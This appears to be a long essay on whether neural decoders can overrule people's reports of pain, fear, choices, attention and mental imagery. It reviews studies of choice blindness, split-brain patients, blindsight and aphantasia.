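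Chronic pain is harder to decode because there is often no stimulus to control, and the pain may hardly change during an hour in a scanner. Electrodes implanted in the brain can record for months. *Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation for Refractory Chronic Pain* proposes pairing such recordings with patients' own pain scores as their pain varies through the day. A group at the University of California, San Francisco did this with four patients, according to the *Proceedings of the Eighth Annual Deep Brain Stimulation Think Tank*. They could tell high-pain from low-pain states using electrodes in the anterior cingulate and orbitofrontal cortex, two areas towards the front of the brain. They hope to use the decoder to trigger electrical stimulation only when the patient needs it.

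A decoder trained on a single patient's reports can learn her mistakes, as can any decoder trained on reports. Here the researchers can't check her scores against a known measure, such as the temperature of a heat stimulus.

### The circularity argument

Brown, Chatterjee and colleagues (2011), in *Towards a Physiology-Based Measure of Pain*, wanted to assess pain without relying on self-report, which they also described as the long-standing gold standard. It is hard to see how a decoder could do better than the standard by which researchers judge it. The worry can be put as an argument:

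1. The evidence that a brain pattern measures pain is that it agrees with what people report.
2. If the evidence for a measure is its agreement with some source, then any disagreement with that source is evidence against the measure.
3. So whenever the pattern and a report disagree, the disagreement is evidence against the pattern.
4. A decoder that loses every disagreement cannot overrule a report.

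The first premise is close to true. Wager and colleagues also showed that the signature responds to temperature and to an opioid, but doctors know largely from patients' reports that opioids relieve pain.

The second premise is weaker, because "that source" could mean reports in general or the one report in dispute. The signature's first study used nearly a thousand ratings from 20 people. One further rating that contradicts the signature also contradicts the pattern in those earlier ratings, and may simply be a bad rating.

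Suppose a volunteer's ratings scatter around her actual pain with a typical error of 1.5 points, because she forgets, rounds, or presses the wrong key. Fitting a decoder to many ratings averages out much of that scatter, so the decoder's typical error might be only 0.8 points. If the two errors are independent, the decoder and a rating will typically differ by √(1.5² + 0.8²), or 1.7 points. A researcher who scored the decoder against her ratings would therefore put its error at 1.7 points and conclude that it was less accurate than asking her, even though its actual error would be about half that of her ratings.

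Averaging reduces only errors that vary from one rating to the next. If all the volunteers understate their pain to seem tough, averaging preserves the understatement and the decoder learns it.

### The thermometer reply

Thermometers went through a similar change. People first had reason to trust them because the readings rose when things felt warmer, and later used the readings to correct the feeling. A cellar feels cool in August and warm in January, but the temperature reading hardly changes, and people now trust the reading over the feeling.

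That confidence needed support beyond a large number of agreements. A good thermometer gives the same reading whenever it is put in melting ice, and thermometers filled with different fluids roughly agree. Physicists eventually developed a theory of temperature that did not mention feelings, and it helped explain why our skin misleads us. Skin responds to how fast it is losing heat and to what it has become used to.

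The pain signature is fairly stable, since it worked on new people and a new scanner, but researchers can't calibrate it against a fixed point the way they can calibrate a thermometer against melting ice. No stimulus produces the same pain in everyone, so Wager and colleagues had to use each volunteer's ratings to choose her temperatures.

Decoders trained on pain ratings do not always agree with other measures of pain. *A distributed brain response predicting the facial expression of acute nociceptive pain* (2024) found that existing brain signatures of pain could not predict how much people's faces showed it. A new signature trained on facial expression had little or no overlap with the old ones. The paper's explanation, that facial expressions and people's ratings convey different aspects of pain, is plausible, but it would mean that facial expression can't be used to check the ratings.

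In Rorty's story, Jones's denial of pain counted for little because it contradicted a finished physiology of sensation. No such theory exists today. Researchers have found no brain area that is active only in pain, and some of the activity they associate with pain also follows painless stimuli that are equally striking. A patient whose report conflicts with the signature is therefore contradicting a set of regression weights rather than an established theory.

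The two cases also differ in a way that more data would not change. A thermometer can show that the cellar is no colder in August, but not that it doesn't feel colder, and pain is a feeling. Defenders of decoding can answer that a rating is not the feeling either, and that a decoder might correct the rating. This seems right for modest corrections, such as changing a healthy volunteer's 6 for forearm heat to a 5. But telling someone who says she is in agony that she feels nothing would require explaining how she could be so wrong, which nobody can currently do.

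### The professional rule

The International Association for the Study of Pain, whose definition of pain the World Health Organization has adopted, has favoured the patient's report since 1979. That year it defined pain as an unpleasant experience associated with tissue damage, "or described in terms of such damage". A note added that if people with no injury regard their experience as pain and report it as injured people do, others should accept it as pain.

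*The Revised IASP definition of pain* (Raja, Carr and colleagues, 2020) describes how the International Association for the Study of Pain revised its definition. Critics had objected that the old wording neglected those who cannot describe what they feel, such as newborn babies. The new definition therefore covers any unpleasant experience that resembles the kind associated with tissue damage, whether or not it is described. Its notes warn against inferring pain solely from activity in sensory neurons. A 2019 draft also said that a person's report of pain "should be accepted as such and respected", but the final version says only that it should be respected, which leaves room to think the report mistaken.

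During the revision, the philosophers Peter Singer, Adam Shriver and Nicholas Shea told the association that its old definition confused what it is to be in pain with how to tell whether someone is in pain. If these are separate questions, a report is evidence of pain, usually the best available, and brain activity may be evidence too. The philosophers suggested listing neural signs alongside verbal and behavioural ones.

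Another task force of the association had already considered brain scans in 2017, two years after a US state court admitted fMRI as evidence of a person's pain. The task force advised against using scans to support or dispute a claim of chronic pain. It held that a patient who honestly reports pain is in pain, which is close to Baier's view that a perfect encephalograph could show that someone was lying, but never that an honest report was mistaken. The task force thought existing scans were too unreliable even to detect lies.

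Its scientific reasons were mostly about calibration. Researchers had developed their decoders largely on brief pain in healthy people, and chronic pain probably looks different in the brain. Responses vary from person to person, and there was no database of what is normal for a given age or sex. Depression and anxiety produce many of the same abnormalities as chronic pain.

Even a decoder that kept its laboratory accuracy would do considerable harm. Suppose 1,000 people claim compensation for pain and 900 of them are honest. With 93% sensitivity and specificity, the scans would miss the pain of 63 honest claimants and correctly find no pain in 93 of the 100 dishonest ones. About 40% of the 156 people whose scans showed no pain would be telling the truth.

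The task force's ethical reasons concerned what would happen once a test existed. Courts might come to expect a scan and hold a refusal against the claimant, which would make a voluntary scan compulsory in practice. Legal systems also tend to demand such proof from people who are already disbelieved. These reasons would still partly apply even if scans improved.

The task force did think scans could eventually be used alongside reports, especially for people who cannot speak. But scans are hard to calibrate for people who can't report their pain. *Inferring pain experience in infants using quantitative whole-brain functional MRI signatures* notes that painful stimuli activate broadly similar areas in infants and adults, but that earlier work had found no response in infants' amygdala or orbitofrontal cortex. Researchers can't ask infants whether this difference affects what they feel.

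### Felt fear and bodily fear

Unlike pain researchers, many researchers who study fear have treated a bodily response as a stand-in for the feeling. They often use skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats, or activity in the amygdala, a small structure deep in the brain involved in responding to threats. Taschereau-Dumouchel, Kawato and Lau (2019) tested this approach in *Multivoxel pattern analysis reveals dissociations between subjective fear and its physiological correlates* by training one decoder on people's fear ratings and another on their skin conductance.

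Their volunteers, all strongly afraid of at least one animal, viewed 3,600 pictures of animals and objects in a scanner. Animals that people rated as more frightening also tended to make them sweat more, but the correlation was only 0.43. One decoder was trained on the fear ratings and another on skin conductance. Each predicted its own measure in 12 new people, scoring about 0.70, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the same people, the skin-conductance decoder also predicted fear ratings better than chance, but the fear decoder could not predict skin conductance. Activity in the amygdala was better for predicting sweating, and activity in several prefrontal areas was better for predicting the ratings.

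The labels limit what this shows about felt fear. The volunteers had rated each kind of animal before the scan, without seeing any frightening pictures, so all of a person's spider pictures had the same label and a decoder could do well just by recognising spiders. Cushing, Lau and colleagues warn in *A double-blind trial of decoded neurofeedback intervention for specific phobias* that this does happen in some visual areas, where the supposed link between fear and brain activity also appears in people who report no fear of the animal. The warning doesn't obviously apply to the prefrontal areas. *A distributed fMRI-based signature for the subjective experience of fear* reduces the problem by training on 67 people's ratings of individual pictures.

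An intervention that changes one and leaves the other alone would be better evidence that the two can change independently. Taschereau-Dumouchel, Cortese and colleagues (2018), in *Towards an unconscious neural reinforcement intervention for common fears*, tried to reduce fear without showing people what they feared. They built a decoder for, say, snakes from other people's brain recordings, translated into the volunteer's own pattern of voxels. In the scanner, the volunteer tried to enlarge a disc on a screen by any mental strategy she liked. The disc grew, and she earned more money, when her visual areas happened to produce the snake pattern, though nobody told her what the pattern was.

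After five days of this, 17 volunteers showed a smaller amygdala response and less sweating when they saw the target animal, but not when they saw another animal they feared. When asked which of the two had been the target, they were right 47% of the time, about what guessing would give. Cushing and colleagues report that the volunteers' fear ratings had not changed.

Cushing and colleagues then ran a double-blind trial, published in 2024, in people with diagnosed phobias of at least two animals. They had planned for 30 participants but could analyse only 18 because of the pandemic. The amygdala response again fell more for the target animal than for the other one. They could not test skin conductance, because the phobic pictures had produced no reliable response even before treatment. Average reported fear of the target rose slightly. The confidence interval excluded a drop of more than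 about a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale, so the trial probably did not miss a large benefit because of its small sample.

Cushing and colleagues think the treatment may act on automatic responses to threat without changing the feeling of fear, which fits both results and doesn't require the patients to be wrong. An experimenter who took amygdala activity as the measure of fear would have to conclude that these patients had become less afraid without noticing. The ratings could still be misleading, since someone who has feared spiders for twenty years may press the same button out of habit. Cushing and colleagues recommend testing whether patients will now go closer to a real animal, which would provide evidence independent of both the scanner and the rating scale.

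## Experiments in which people misreport their own choices

An experimenter can check some reports about choices because she can control some of the facts behind a choice, whereas nobody can check a pain rating against the pain itself. She can vary what influences a choice, or secretly change what the person receives afterwards, and then ask the person about the choice. If the answer contradicts what she arranged, she knows without a decoder that it is wrong. Psychologists call a false account of one's own state or reasons a confabulation if the person giving it doesn't realise it is false.

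### Reasons people give

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 shoppers which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewer suggested that position had influenced them, virtually everyone denied it.

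In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words, some of which were meant to influence their answers in a later task. For example, learning "ocean–moon" was meant to make "Tide" come to mind when the experimenter asked for the name of a detergent. On average, the word pairs raised the frequency of the intended answers from 10% to 20%. Students almost never mentioned the word pairs when explaining their answers, and instead said things like "My mother uses Tide".

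These results show that the students' explanations left out a real influence, but they don't show which students it affected. If 10% would have given the answer anyway, the word pair made the difference for only about half of those who gave it, so a student who says she gave that answer because her mother uses the detergent may be right.

The stocking experiment has a similar problem. The right-hand pair may really have felt sheerer to a shopper because of its position, in which case her reason was incomplete but not false. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that people may often have been correct in naming some other factor as more important. They also acknowledged that they had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong.

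Their most useful experiment compared people's explanations with outsiders' guesses. Women read a job applicant's file and judged how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she was. The experimenters varied five details, such as whether she had spilled coffee during her interview, to measure how much each one affected the judgments. The women's accounts of what had influenced their liking for her did not match the actual effects (a correlation of −0.31), but their accounts of what had influenced their judgments of her intelligence matched closely (0.94). Outsiders who had never seen the file, and had only a brief description of each detail, guessed the effects on intelligence judgments just as well (0.98).

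Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups were applying the same common-sense theories about what affects a judgment, which are sometimes right. They proposed that an accurate report should count as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. This is a good, demanding test because it can reveal when a correct report did not come from introspection.

### Split-brain patients

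Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the main bundle of nerve fibres between the two halves of the brain. An experimenter can then show a picture to only one hemisphere. The psychologist Michael Gazzaniga and his colleagues used this to study how patients explain actions prompted by something shown only to the hemisphere that does not control speech, usually the right.

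*Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* describes a well-known split-brain case. An experimenter showed a chicken claw to a patient's left hemisphere and a snow scene to his right, then asked him to choose matching cards. He pointed to a chicken with his right hand, which the left hemisphere controls, and to a shovel with his left. When the experimenter asked why, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. *A little history goes a long way* describes another case, in which the experimenter showed a patient's right hemisphere the instruction to stand up. The patient stood and explained, "Oh, I needed to stretch."

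Here the experimenter knows the cause of an individual action and knows that the speaking hemisphere had no access to it. This is much stronger evidence than the stockings experiment provides. It shows that a person can give a fluent and apparently sincere explanation without any information about the real reason.

It is less clear how far this applies to other people. The review *Split-Brain* points out that the research is based on a small group of patients who did not all have the same operation. Surgeons cut every connecting bundle between the hemispheres in some patients and only the corpus callosum in others.

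Researchers also disagree about whether these patients have one consciousness or two. Some of Gazzaniga's results suggested that the right hemisphere has its own awareness of self, but whether this is true of every patient is unresolved. If the right hemisphere is a second conscious subject, the speaker's false explanation would be more like a wrong guess about someone else's action than a failure to know his own mind.

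### Choice blindness

The Swedish psychologists Petter Johansson and Lars Hall found a way to catch individual errors in people with intact brains. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), they and their colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces each and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the face they had not chosen, then asked why they had chosen it.

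Participants immediately noticed only 46 of 354 face swaps, or 13%. Including swaps they said afterwards that they had noticed raises the figure to at most 26%. Johansson and colleagues call this failure to notice "choice blindness". Independent raters found that participants' explanations for choosing the swapped faces were as detailed, emotional and certain as their explanations for choosing faces they had really chosen.

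Some explanations mentioned features that only the swapped face had. For instance, a participant who had chosen a blonde woman might say they chose her for her dark hair. That cannot have been the reason for the original choice, so the experimenter can identify a false explanation on a single trial. Other explanations fitted only the original face, such as praise for the woman's smile when the woman in the swapped photograph looks solemn. Many were too vague to classify because they mentioned features that both faces had, such as a nose.

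In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006), Hall, Johansson and colleagues presented choice blindness as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work, which they thought no experimental programme had taken up. Detection rates in later studies have varied. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that people detected 34% of swaps with neutral faces and 18% with sad ones. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, the experimenters altered people's ratings on a scale, and participants detected 40.5% of 264 changes.

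All these rates depend on participants saying they noticed. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tested whether some people notice and say nothing. They ran the task on a computer, explained the trick afterwards, and asked participants to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet showing every pair. With colour photographs, participants picked out 83% of the swaps they had not mentioned at the time. Some had assumed they had pressed the wrong key, and others thought the swaps were part of the experiment. Of the ten people who had never mentioned a swap, eight said they had given reasons for the picture they were shown. Those people were playing along, so their false reasons were not confabulations.

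When the stimuli were faces, as in Johansson and Hall's work, participants later picked out only 29% of the swaps they had not mentioned. They may have missed the rest, or noticed them and then forgotten which faces were involved. Their pupils widened on swapped trials whether or not they mentioned the swap, which suggests surprise but doesn't establish that they were aware of it. The memory test is also imperfect, because a person who knows about the trick can work out which face she would have preferred.

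Reluctance to speak up does not seem to fully explain why people accept false feedback. In a thesis at Lund University, Vogel found that people still missed it when the experimenters had told them to look for it. People can also make the opposite error. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found that people confidently rejected the outcome they had wanted if they had reached it through an incorrect movement. People seem to judge what they chose partly from what their hand did and what they received.

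### When people report accurately

A better method of questioning can help people detect many more swaps. Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, repeated the face experiment with 30 people. On some swapped trials, before the participant saw the photograph again, an interviewer helped her relive the moment of choosing. The interviewer asked what she had looked at first, what happened next, and how she knew she had decided, but never why she had chosen the face. Participants detected 80% of swaps after such an interview and 33% without one.

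Petitmengin and colleagues concluded that people can gain access to their decision processes with expert help. But the interviews lasted 17 to 45 minutes, and anyone who spends that long recalling a face will probably notice when handed a different one. Better memory for the face, rather than better access to the decision, could therefore explain the result. The interviewer also knew which photographs had been swapped.

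Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, provide stronger evidence that people can know how they choose. Each participant made 100 choices between two rental homes or two films that differed in nine features, such as size or plot quality, and then rated how much each feature had mattered. The researchers compared each participant's ratings with the weights that best predicted that person's choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films.

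Morris and colleagues also ran Nisbett and Wilson's test. They showed observers all of another person's choices and paid them more for more accurate descriptions of how that person had chosen. The observers' correlations were still lower than the choosers', by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. The choosers knew something about their decisions that an attentive outsider could not infer from the choices alone.

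These results are compatible with those of the stocking experiment. Morris and colleagues told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, and asked about features they had been comparing throughout. A shopper has no reason to monitor how a table's layout affects her judgment. In *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind*, Morris (2025) argues that people may miss many of their own mental processes only because they are attending to something else, and could learn to notice them. He accepts that there is very little direct evidence for this so far.

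### Errors about causes and errors about content

Nisbett and Wilson's conclusion was narrower than its reputation suggests. They wrote that people know what they are attending to and what they are currently sensing, and that they know more about their own emotions and plans than observers do. They doubted that people can observe the processes that produce these states. A shopper who says she chose a pair of stockings because it feels sheer is reporting a sensation, but she is also making a claim about what caused her choice. She may be no better than a stranger at judging that cause.

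Most of the evidence on confabulation therefore has little bearing on the volunteer who tries to picture a grating and reports that no image came, because she is describing her present state, not explaining how it arose. A researcher who trusts her less because shoppers give wrong reasons for their choices is applying the error rate for one kind of question to another.

Choice blindness is somewhat closer to her case, because the participant is wrong about what she chose a few seconds ago as well as why. But she sees the photograph in her hand clearly. When she cites the woman's dark hair, she is describing the photograph correctly, and that description shows that her account of the choice is false.

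To test reports of content directly, an experimenter would have to ask what a person is attending to, or was attending to a moment ago, and check the answer against an independent measure, which a decoder might provide.

### A decoder inside the experiment

Rebouillat, Leonetti and Kouider (2021), in *People confabulate with high confidence*, asked 30 people to look at a transparent face superimposed on a spiral and attend to whichever they liked. Each image faded and returned almost twice a second, and was clearest when the other was faintest. Scalp electrodes recorded brain activity (EEG). A decoder reconstructed a rhythm from the recording and selected the image whose rhythm matched it more closely.

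The researchers had trained a separate decoder for each participant on 30 trials in which a letter indicated which image to attend to. On held-out trials, the decoders' output matched the instruction 78.1% of the time on average.

In the main experiment, participants freely chose which image to attend to for five seconds at a time, then saw a half-second display that was supposed to show which one they had chosen. The display showed the decoder's answer on three-quarters of trials and the opposite answer on the rest. Participants knew the feedback could be wrong. They then reported which image they had been attending to and how confident they were.

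Reports matched the decoder's answer on 71% of trials after feedback that showed that answer, and on 57% after reversed feedback. Rebouillat and colleagues treat a report that contradicts the decoder after reversed feedback as a confabulation, but some of these reports may be accurate because the decoder makes errors. If it is right 78% of the time, a participant who reports her attention perfectly will still contradict it on about 22% of trials. Reversed feedback on those trials is correct, since it is the opposite of a wrong answer.

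### What random feedback can establish

Decoder errors can lower both percentages, but they can't by themselves create the gap between 71% and 57%. Rebouillat and colleagues assigned the type of feedback to each trial before the experiment began, independently of the decoder's output, so the decoder should have been wrong equally often before both types. A perfect reporter who ignored the feedback would match the decoder about 78% of the time in either case.

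The argument would hold even if the decoder chose the display at random. If people then reported "face" more often after seeing a face than after seeing a spiral, the feedback would still be affecting their reports, because the display would be unrelated to what they had attended to. What they had attended to was settled before the display appeared, so if the display determines which image a person reports, one of the two displays must lead her to give a false report.

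The 14-point gap implies that the feedback determined the report on at least 14% of trials. To estimate how often people were wrong overall, we also need to know how accurate the decoder was. If it was right 78.1% of the time in the main experiment and its errors were independent of the participants', the published percentages imply that people reported correctly about 82% of the time after feedback that was actually correct and 68% after feedback that was actually wrong. If the decoder's accuracy fell to 70% once people could choose freely, the figures would be 92% and 78%, which are still 14 points apart.

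In a separate block without feedback, 16 of the participants matched the decoder less often than after feedback showing its answer, but more often than after reversed feedback, so feedback could both help and mislead them.

An individual trial is much harder to interpret. Suppose the decoder's output is "spiral", the reversed feedback shows a face, and the participant reports the face. She may have attended to the spiral and been misled by the feedback. She may have attended to the face, in which case the decoder was wrong. Or she may have attended to the spiral but pressed the wrong button for reasons unrelated to the feedback.

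The same assumptions as before, with a decoder that is right 78.1% of the time, give a rough idea of how common these are. In 1,000 trials with reversed feedback, 430 reports would contradict the decoder. The participant would be right in about 180 of these and wrong in about 250, but she would have made roughly 140 of those mistakes even after correct feedback. That leaves about 110 trials, or a quarter of the supposed confabulations, in which the false feedback caused the error, and the data don't identify which trials those are.

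### Confident confabulation

The same objection applies more strongly to the finding in the paper's title. After feedback showing the decoder's answer, confident reports matched the decoder 80% of the time, compared with 58% for unconfident reports. After reversed feedback, the figures were 46% for confident reports and 66% for unconfident ones. Rebouillat and colleagues conclude that people who accept false feedback are more confident than people who resist it.

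Decoder errors could produce this reversal even if nobody gave a false report. For example, a participant might always report correctly, but be confident on 80% of trials when the feedback agrees with her and on only 40% when it doesn't. Suppose she completes 1,000 trials with reversed feedback, and the decoder is right on 780 of them. On those 780 trials the feedback is wrong, so she contradicts it, with confidence on 312. On the other 220 the feedback is right, so she agrees with it, with confidence on 176.

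Her confident reports then match the decoder 64% of the time and her unconfident reports 91%. By the researchers' criterion, she is a confident confabulator, although she has made no mistakes. The effect of feedback on the real participants' reports shows that they weren't like her. But the reversal in confidence is only weak evidence that people were confident when they were wrong.

### The researchers' own check

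Rebouillat and colleagues knew that their decoder could misclassify trials. They found that reports matched the decoder's output more often when the EEG strongly favoured one image, and took this to mean that people report their attention better when the internal evidence is strong. An obvious alternative explanation is that the decoder was more accurate on those trials.

To test this, the researchers re-examined a practice session in which participants had been told which image to attend to. The EEG favoured one image just as strongly when the decoder was wrong as when it was right. If that also held in the main experiment, decoder errors would not explain why reports matched better on trials with a strong signal.

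This is a sensible check, but the practice session had only 20 trials per person, and participants were following an instruction. In the main experiment they could switch between the images whenever they liked. A person who switched in the last second might report the new image correctly while the decoder, which used several seconds of recording, still indicated the old one. Rebouillat and colleagues removed trials on which a late switch seemed possible and got the same results. But they had no independent record of what people attended to when choosing freely, so they could not measure the decoder's accuracy on those choices. The check also could not establish whether any particular report was false.

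It also leaves open whether the feedback changed what people believed or only what they answered. The display agreed with the decoder three times out of four, so a participant who was unsure could reasonably have followed it, and her report would then partly repeat the feedback. If researchers show a person a brain readout before asking about her experience, her answer is no longer an independent check on the decoder. Rorty's Jones has this problem when he watches his own encephalograph while deciding whether he is in pain.

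## Content that can be decoded although the person denies it or is not asked

Patients with blindsight can guess accurately about things they deny seeing. People with aphantasia deny having mental images even while a decoder identifies what they are trying to imagine. In both conditions, the brain has information that the person does not report experiencing. Researchers disagree about whether the person also has an experience that they don't report.

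### Blindsight and the threshold for saying "yes"

The primary visual cortex on each side of the brain handles the opposite half of the visual field. The most studied blindsight patient, known as GY, lost almost all of his left primary visual cortex after a traffic accident when he was eight. He reports having no vision to his right, and as a boy he used to walk into lamp-posts. When experimenters flash a bright spot in his blind field and ask whether he saw it, he almost always says no.

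When researchers make GY, a patient with blindsight, guess which way something in his blind field is moving, he is almost perfectly accurate in some conditions. Another patient, DB, could tell an X from an O by guessing. Most researchers regard this as perception without awareness. Phillips, in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision*, argues that these patients have conscious but severely degraded vision, and are too cautious to call it seeing.

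His argument uses signal detection theory, which separates how much information a person has from how much they require before saying "yes". Activity in the visual system fluctuates randomly even when there is nothing to see. Suppose a spot of light raises that activity by two standard deviations on average, and a patient says "yes" only when it is at least three standard deviations above its average for a blank screen. He will report about 16% of the spots and almost never report one that isn't there. If the experimenter instead shows a spot in one of two time intervals and asks which one contained it, the patient needs no threshold. He can pick the interval with more activity, and he will be right about 92% of the time.

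The psychologists Azzopardi and Cowey found that GY's threshold was roughly this cautious when he answered yes/no questions, but that he showed essentially no bias when he had to choose between intervals. They thought this difference could explain his blindsight for moving stimuli. For static stimuli, he still had more information when choosing than when answering yes or no. They later suggested that his threshold for static stimuli might be unstable, which would make his yes/no answers look less informed than they were.

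A decoder with two labels always has to pick one, like a patient who is made to guess, whereas the person has usually answered a yes/no question using her own threshold for saying yes. The decoder will therefore sometimes identify content that she denies, even if it has no more information than she does. For a fair comparison, the experimenter would have to make her choose between the same two labels.

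### Whether caution explains GY's denials

Michel and Lau, in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, think that caution about reporting awareness cannot explain some of GY's results. In one experiment, researchers showed weaker stimuli in his good field so that he was equally accurate on both sides. He reported awareness on 43% of trials in the good field and 3% in the blind field. He was just as willing to bet money on his answers in the blind field as in the good field, which makes a general lack of confidence an unlikely explanation. But his bets in the blind field were a poorer guide to whether he was right.

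Phillips replies that equal scores do not imply equal experiences. A colour-blind person can tell that a traffic light is red from the position of the lit lamp, and someone who cannot recognise shapes can tell from its colour. If what GY experiences in his blind field is strange enough, he may not count it as seeing.

The wording of the question matters. When experimenters asked GY whether he was "aware" of a stimulus, instead of whether he had "seen" it, he reported stimuli across almost his whole visual field. Michel and Lau suspect that he had learned to notice side effects of a stimulus, such as his own eye movements, from which he could infer that something was there but not what it was. If so, his awareness was too unspecific to explain how he could tell stimuli apart.

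Another experiment tried to avoid asking about awareness. The researchers showed GY a grating in one of two places and told him to choose the place where it was *not*. Somebody who consciously saw the grating should find this easy. In his blind field, at high contrast, GY chose the grating's actual location 62% of the time, almost as often as when told to choose it (64%). Phillips points out that GY may have followed his usual hunch unless he was sure he saw something, in which case his cautious threshold would have affected this test too.

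The two sides also disagree about signals below the threshold for answering "yes". Phillips thinks they can be faint experiences that the patient does not acknowledge. Michel and Lau distinguish this threshold from a threshold for having an experience at all. They argue that neurons that respond to elephants occasionally fire when there is no elephant, but people do not have a faint experience of an elephant each time. A signal could therefore be strong enough to improve a guess but too weak to produce any experience. They accept that no one can tell from a person's answers alone which threshold is responsible.

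Phillips, in *Better methods won't achieve consensus in consciousness science*, argues that better rating scales and more trials would not settle this, because researchers would still disagree about how the measurements relate to consciousness. That seems right. GY's betting is good evidence against ordinary caution, since he made all the bets in the same experiment. But it mainly shows that he was bad at judging which of his answers were correct, and a person with very degraded experience might also be bad at that. (*How (not) to underestimate unconscious perception* makes the opposite complaint about the field, that many common procedures are too reluctant to classify perception as unconscious.)

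### People who report no mental images

People with aphantasia report that they cannot voluntarily form mental images. Estimates of its prevalence range from about 1% to 4% of the population. Researchers usually identify aphantasia with a questionnaire that asks people to visualise scenes such as a rising sun and rate each image from 1 (no image at all) to 5 (as vivid as normal vision). There are sixteen ratings, so the lowest possible total is 16. Researchers have not agreed on a cut-off for aphantasia and have used totals between 23 and 32.

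Aphantasia is puzzling because people who have it do well on tasks that seem to require mental images. *Aphantasia reimagined* (Phillips, 2025) describes several. In one, people judge whether two drawings show the same object from different angles. People with aphantasia, like others, take longer the further they have to rotate the object in their minds. In another study, participants saw a striped patch for a quarter of a second and had to reproduce its tilt nine seconds later, sometimes after a second memory task. The researchers designed the study to prevent people from relying on words, but those with the lowest possible questionnaire score did as well as everyone else.

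Other measures support what people with aphantasia report. Most people's pupils shrink when they imagine something bright, and most people sweat when they read a frightening story. Researchers found neither response in people with aphantasia, although frightening pictures did make them sweat. Researchers have also used binocular rivalry, in which each eye sees a different pattern and the person's experience alternates between the two. Imagining one of the patterns beforehand makes most people more likely to see it first, but had no such effect in people with aphantasia.

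People with aphantasia are therefore unlikely to have ordinary visual images and merely describe them differently. Many also report vivid imagery in other senses. Phillips, who considers himself aphantasic, says he can imagine sounds perfectly well but that nothing similar happens with sights. This comparison gives him some idea of what he is denying when he says he has no visual imagery.

### Decoding an attempt to imagine

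Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Imageless imagery in aphantasia revealed by early visual cortex decoding*, tested whether people with aphantasia, who report little or no visual imagery, nevertheless have image-like activity in primary visual cortex. They compared 14 people with aphantasia and 18 controls, after checking each person's imagery with a questionnaire and binocular rivalry. Dolan (2025) reports in *Neuroscientists detect decodable imagery signals in brains of people with aphantasia* that a cue indicated which coloured striped patch to imagine and where to place it. Participants then rated the image's vividness from 1 to 4, and those with aphantasia gave ratings averaging around 1.

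Chang and colleagues could decode which pattern a person was trying to imagine as accurately in people with aphantasia as in controls, but the location of the activity differed. In normal vision, a patch on the left produces a stronger response in the right hemisphere. Controls showed the same arrangement when they imagined a patch, while people with aphantasia showed stronger activity on the same side as the patch.

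The groups also differed in cross-decoding. In the controls, a decoder trained on seeing also worked on imagining, and vice versa, but in people with aphantasia neither worked.

Attempts to imagine something can be decodable without being cross-decodable. Suppose that seeing a left-tilted pattern produces activity of 6 in voxel A and 4 in voxel B, and seeing a right-tilted pattern produces 4 in A and 6 in B. A decoder trained on seeing classifies the tilt by which voxel is more active. Now suppose that trying to imagine the left-tilted pattern produces 6 in both voxels, and trying to imagine the right-tilted one produces 4 in both. A decoder trained on these attempts can distinguish them perfectly by their total activity, but the decoder trained on seeing performs at chance because A and B are always equal.

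The training labels for the imagery decoder came from the cue, so its success shows that activity in visual cortex depended on what people had been told to imagine. They may have had a faint or unconscious picture, or they may have been silently naming the pattern. Dolan reports that people with aphantasia had stronger activity in areas associated with language and hearing when they tried to imagine things. Chang and colleagues did not track eye movements in the scanner, so small differences in where people looked could have contributed.

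The location of the activity does not settle this either. Phillips cites an experiment in which blindfolded people heard or imagined different kinds of sound, and researchers could tell from activity in early visual cortex which kind it was. This is another reason to doubt the decoder's dictum.

The decoder used on the volunteer who tried and failed to picture a left-tilted grating was trained on gratings she had seen. If her brain worked like those of Chang's aphantasia group, that decoder would have done no better than chance, giving no reason to doubt her report. Only a decoder trained on her attempts to picture gratings could have identified the grating, and what it detected might not have been a mental picture.

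### Is it imagery?

The philosopher Bence Nanay defines mental imagery as perceptual representation that sensory input does not directly trigger. This definition does not require imagery to be conscious, and Nanay has suggested that some people with aphantasia have unconscious imagery. Joel Pearson, one of Chang's co-authors, holds a similar view. *Mind blindness decoded* (Matson, 2025) quotes him as saying that people with aphantasia "do seem to have images of a sort", too weak or distorted to become conscious.

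In *Aphantasia as imagery blindsight*, Michel, Morales and colleagues defend this position against alternatives. They argue that people could hardly rotate shapes in their minds without some kind of image to rotate. They also cite *Working memory signals in early visual cortex are present*, in which Weber and colleagues (2024) reconstructed remembered pictures from activity in early visual cortex. The reconstructions were equally accurate for people with strong and weak imagery. Their accuracy also closely matched how precisely each group remembered the pictures, which suggests that the information may have helped them do the task.

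The missing pupil and sweat responses are a problem for this view, because if unconscious images can support memory, one might expect them to affect the pupils too. Michel and colleagues reply that participants may not have followed the instruction to form images, since it may seem impossible to someone who is never aware of forming one. Phillips finds this implausible because stories prompt images without any instruction, and the experimenters checked that participants had understood the stories. In the pupil study, the pupils of people with aphantasia widened as usual when they tried to imagine more objects, so they were making an effort. And if Chang's participants produced imagery without any special incentive, it isn't clear why the others would not have. Phillips's argument seems stronger, though it counts more against unconscious imagery that works like ordinary imagery than against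 unconscious imagery of every kind.

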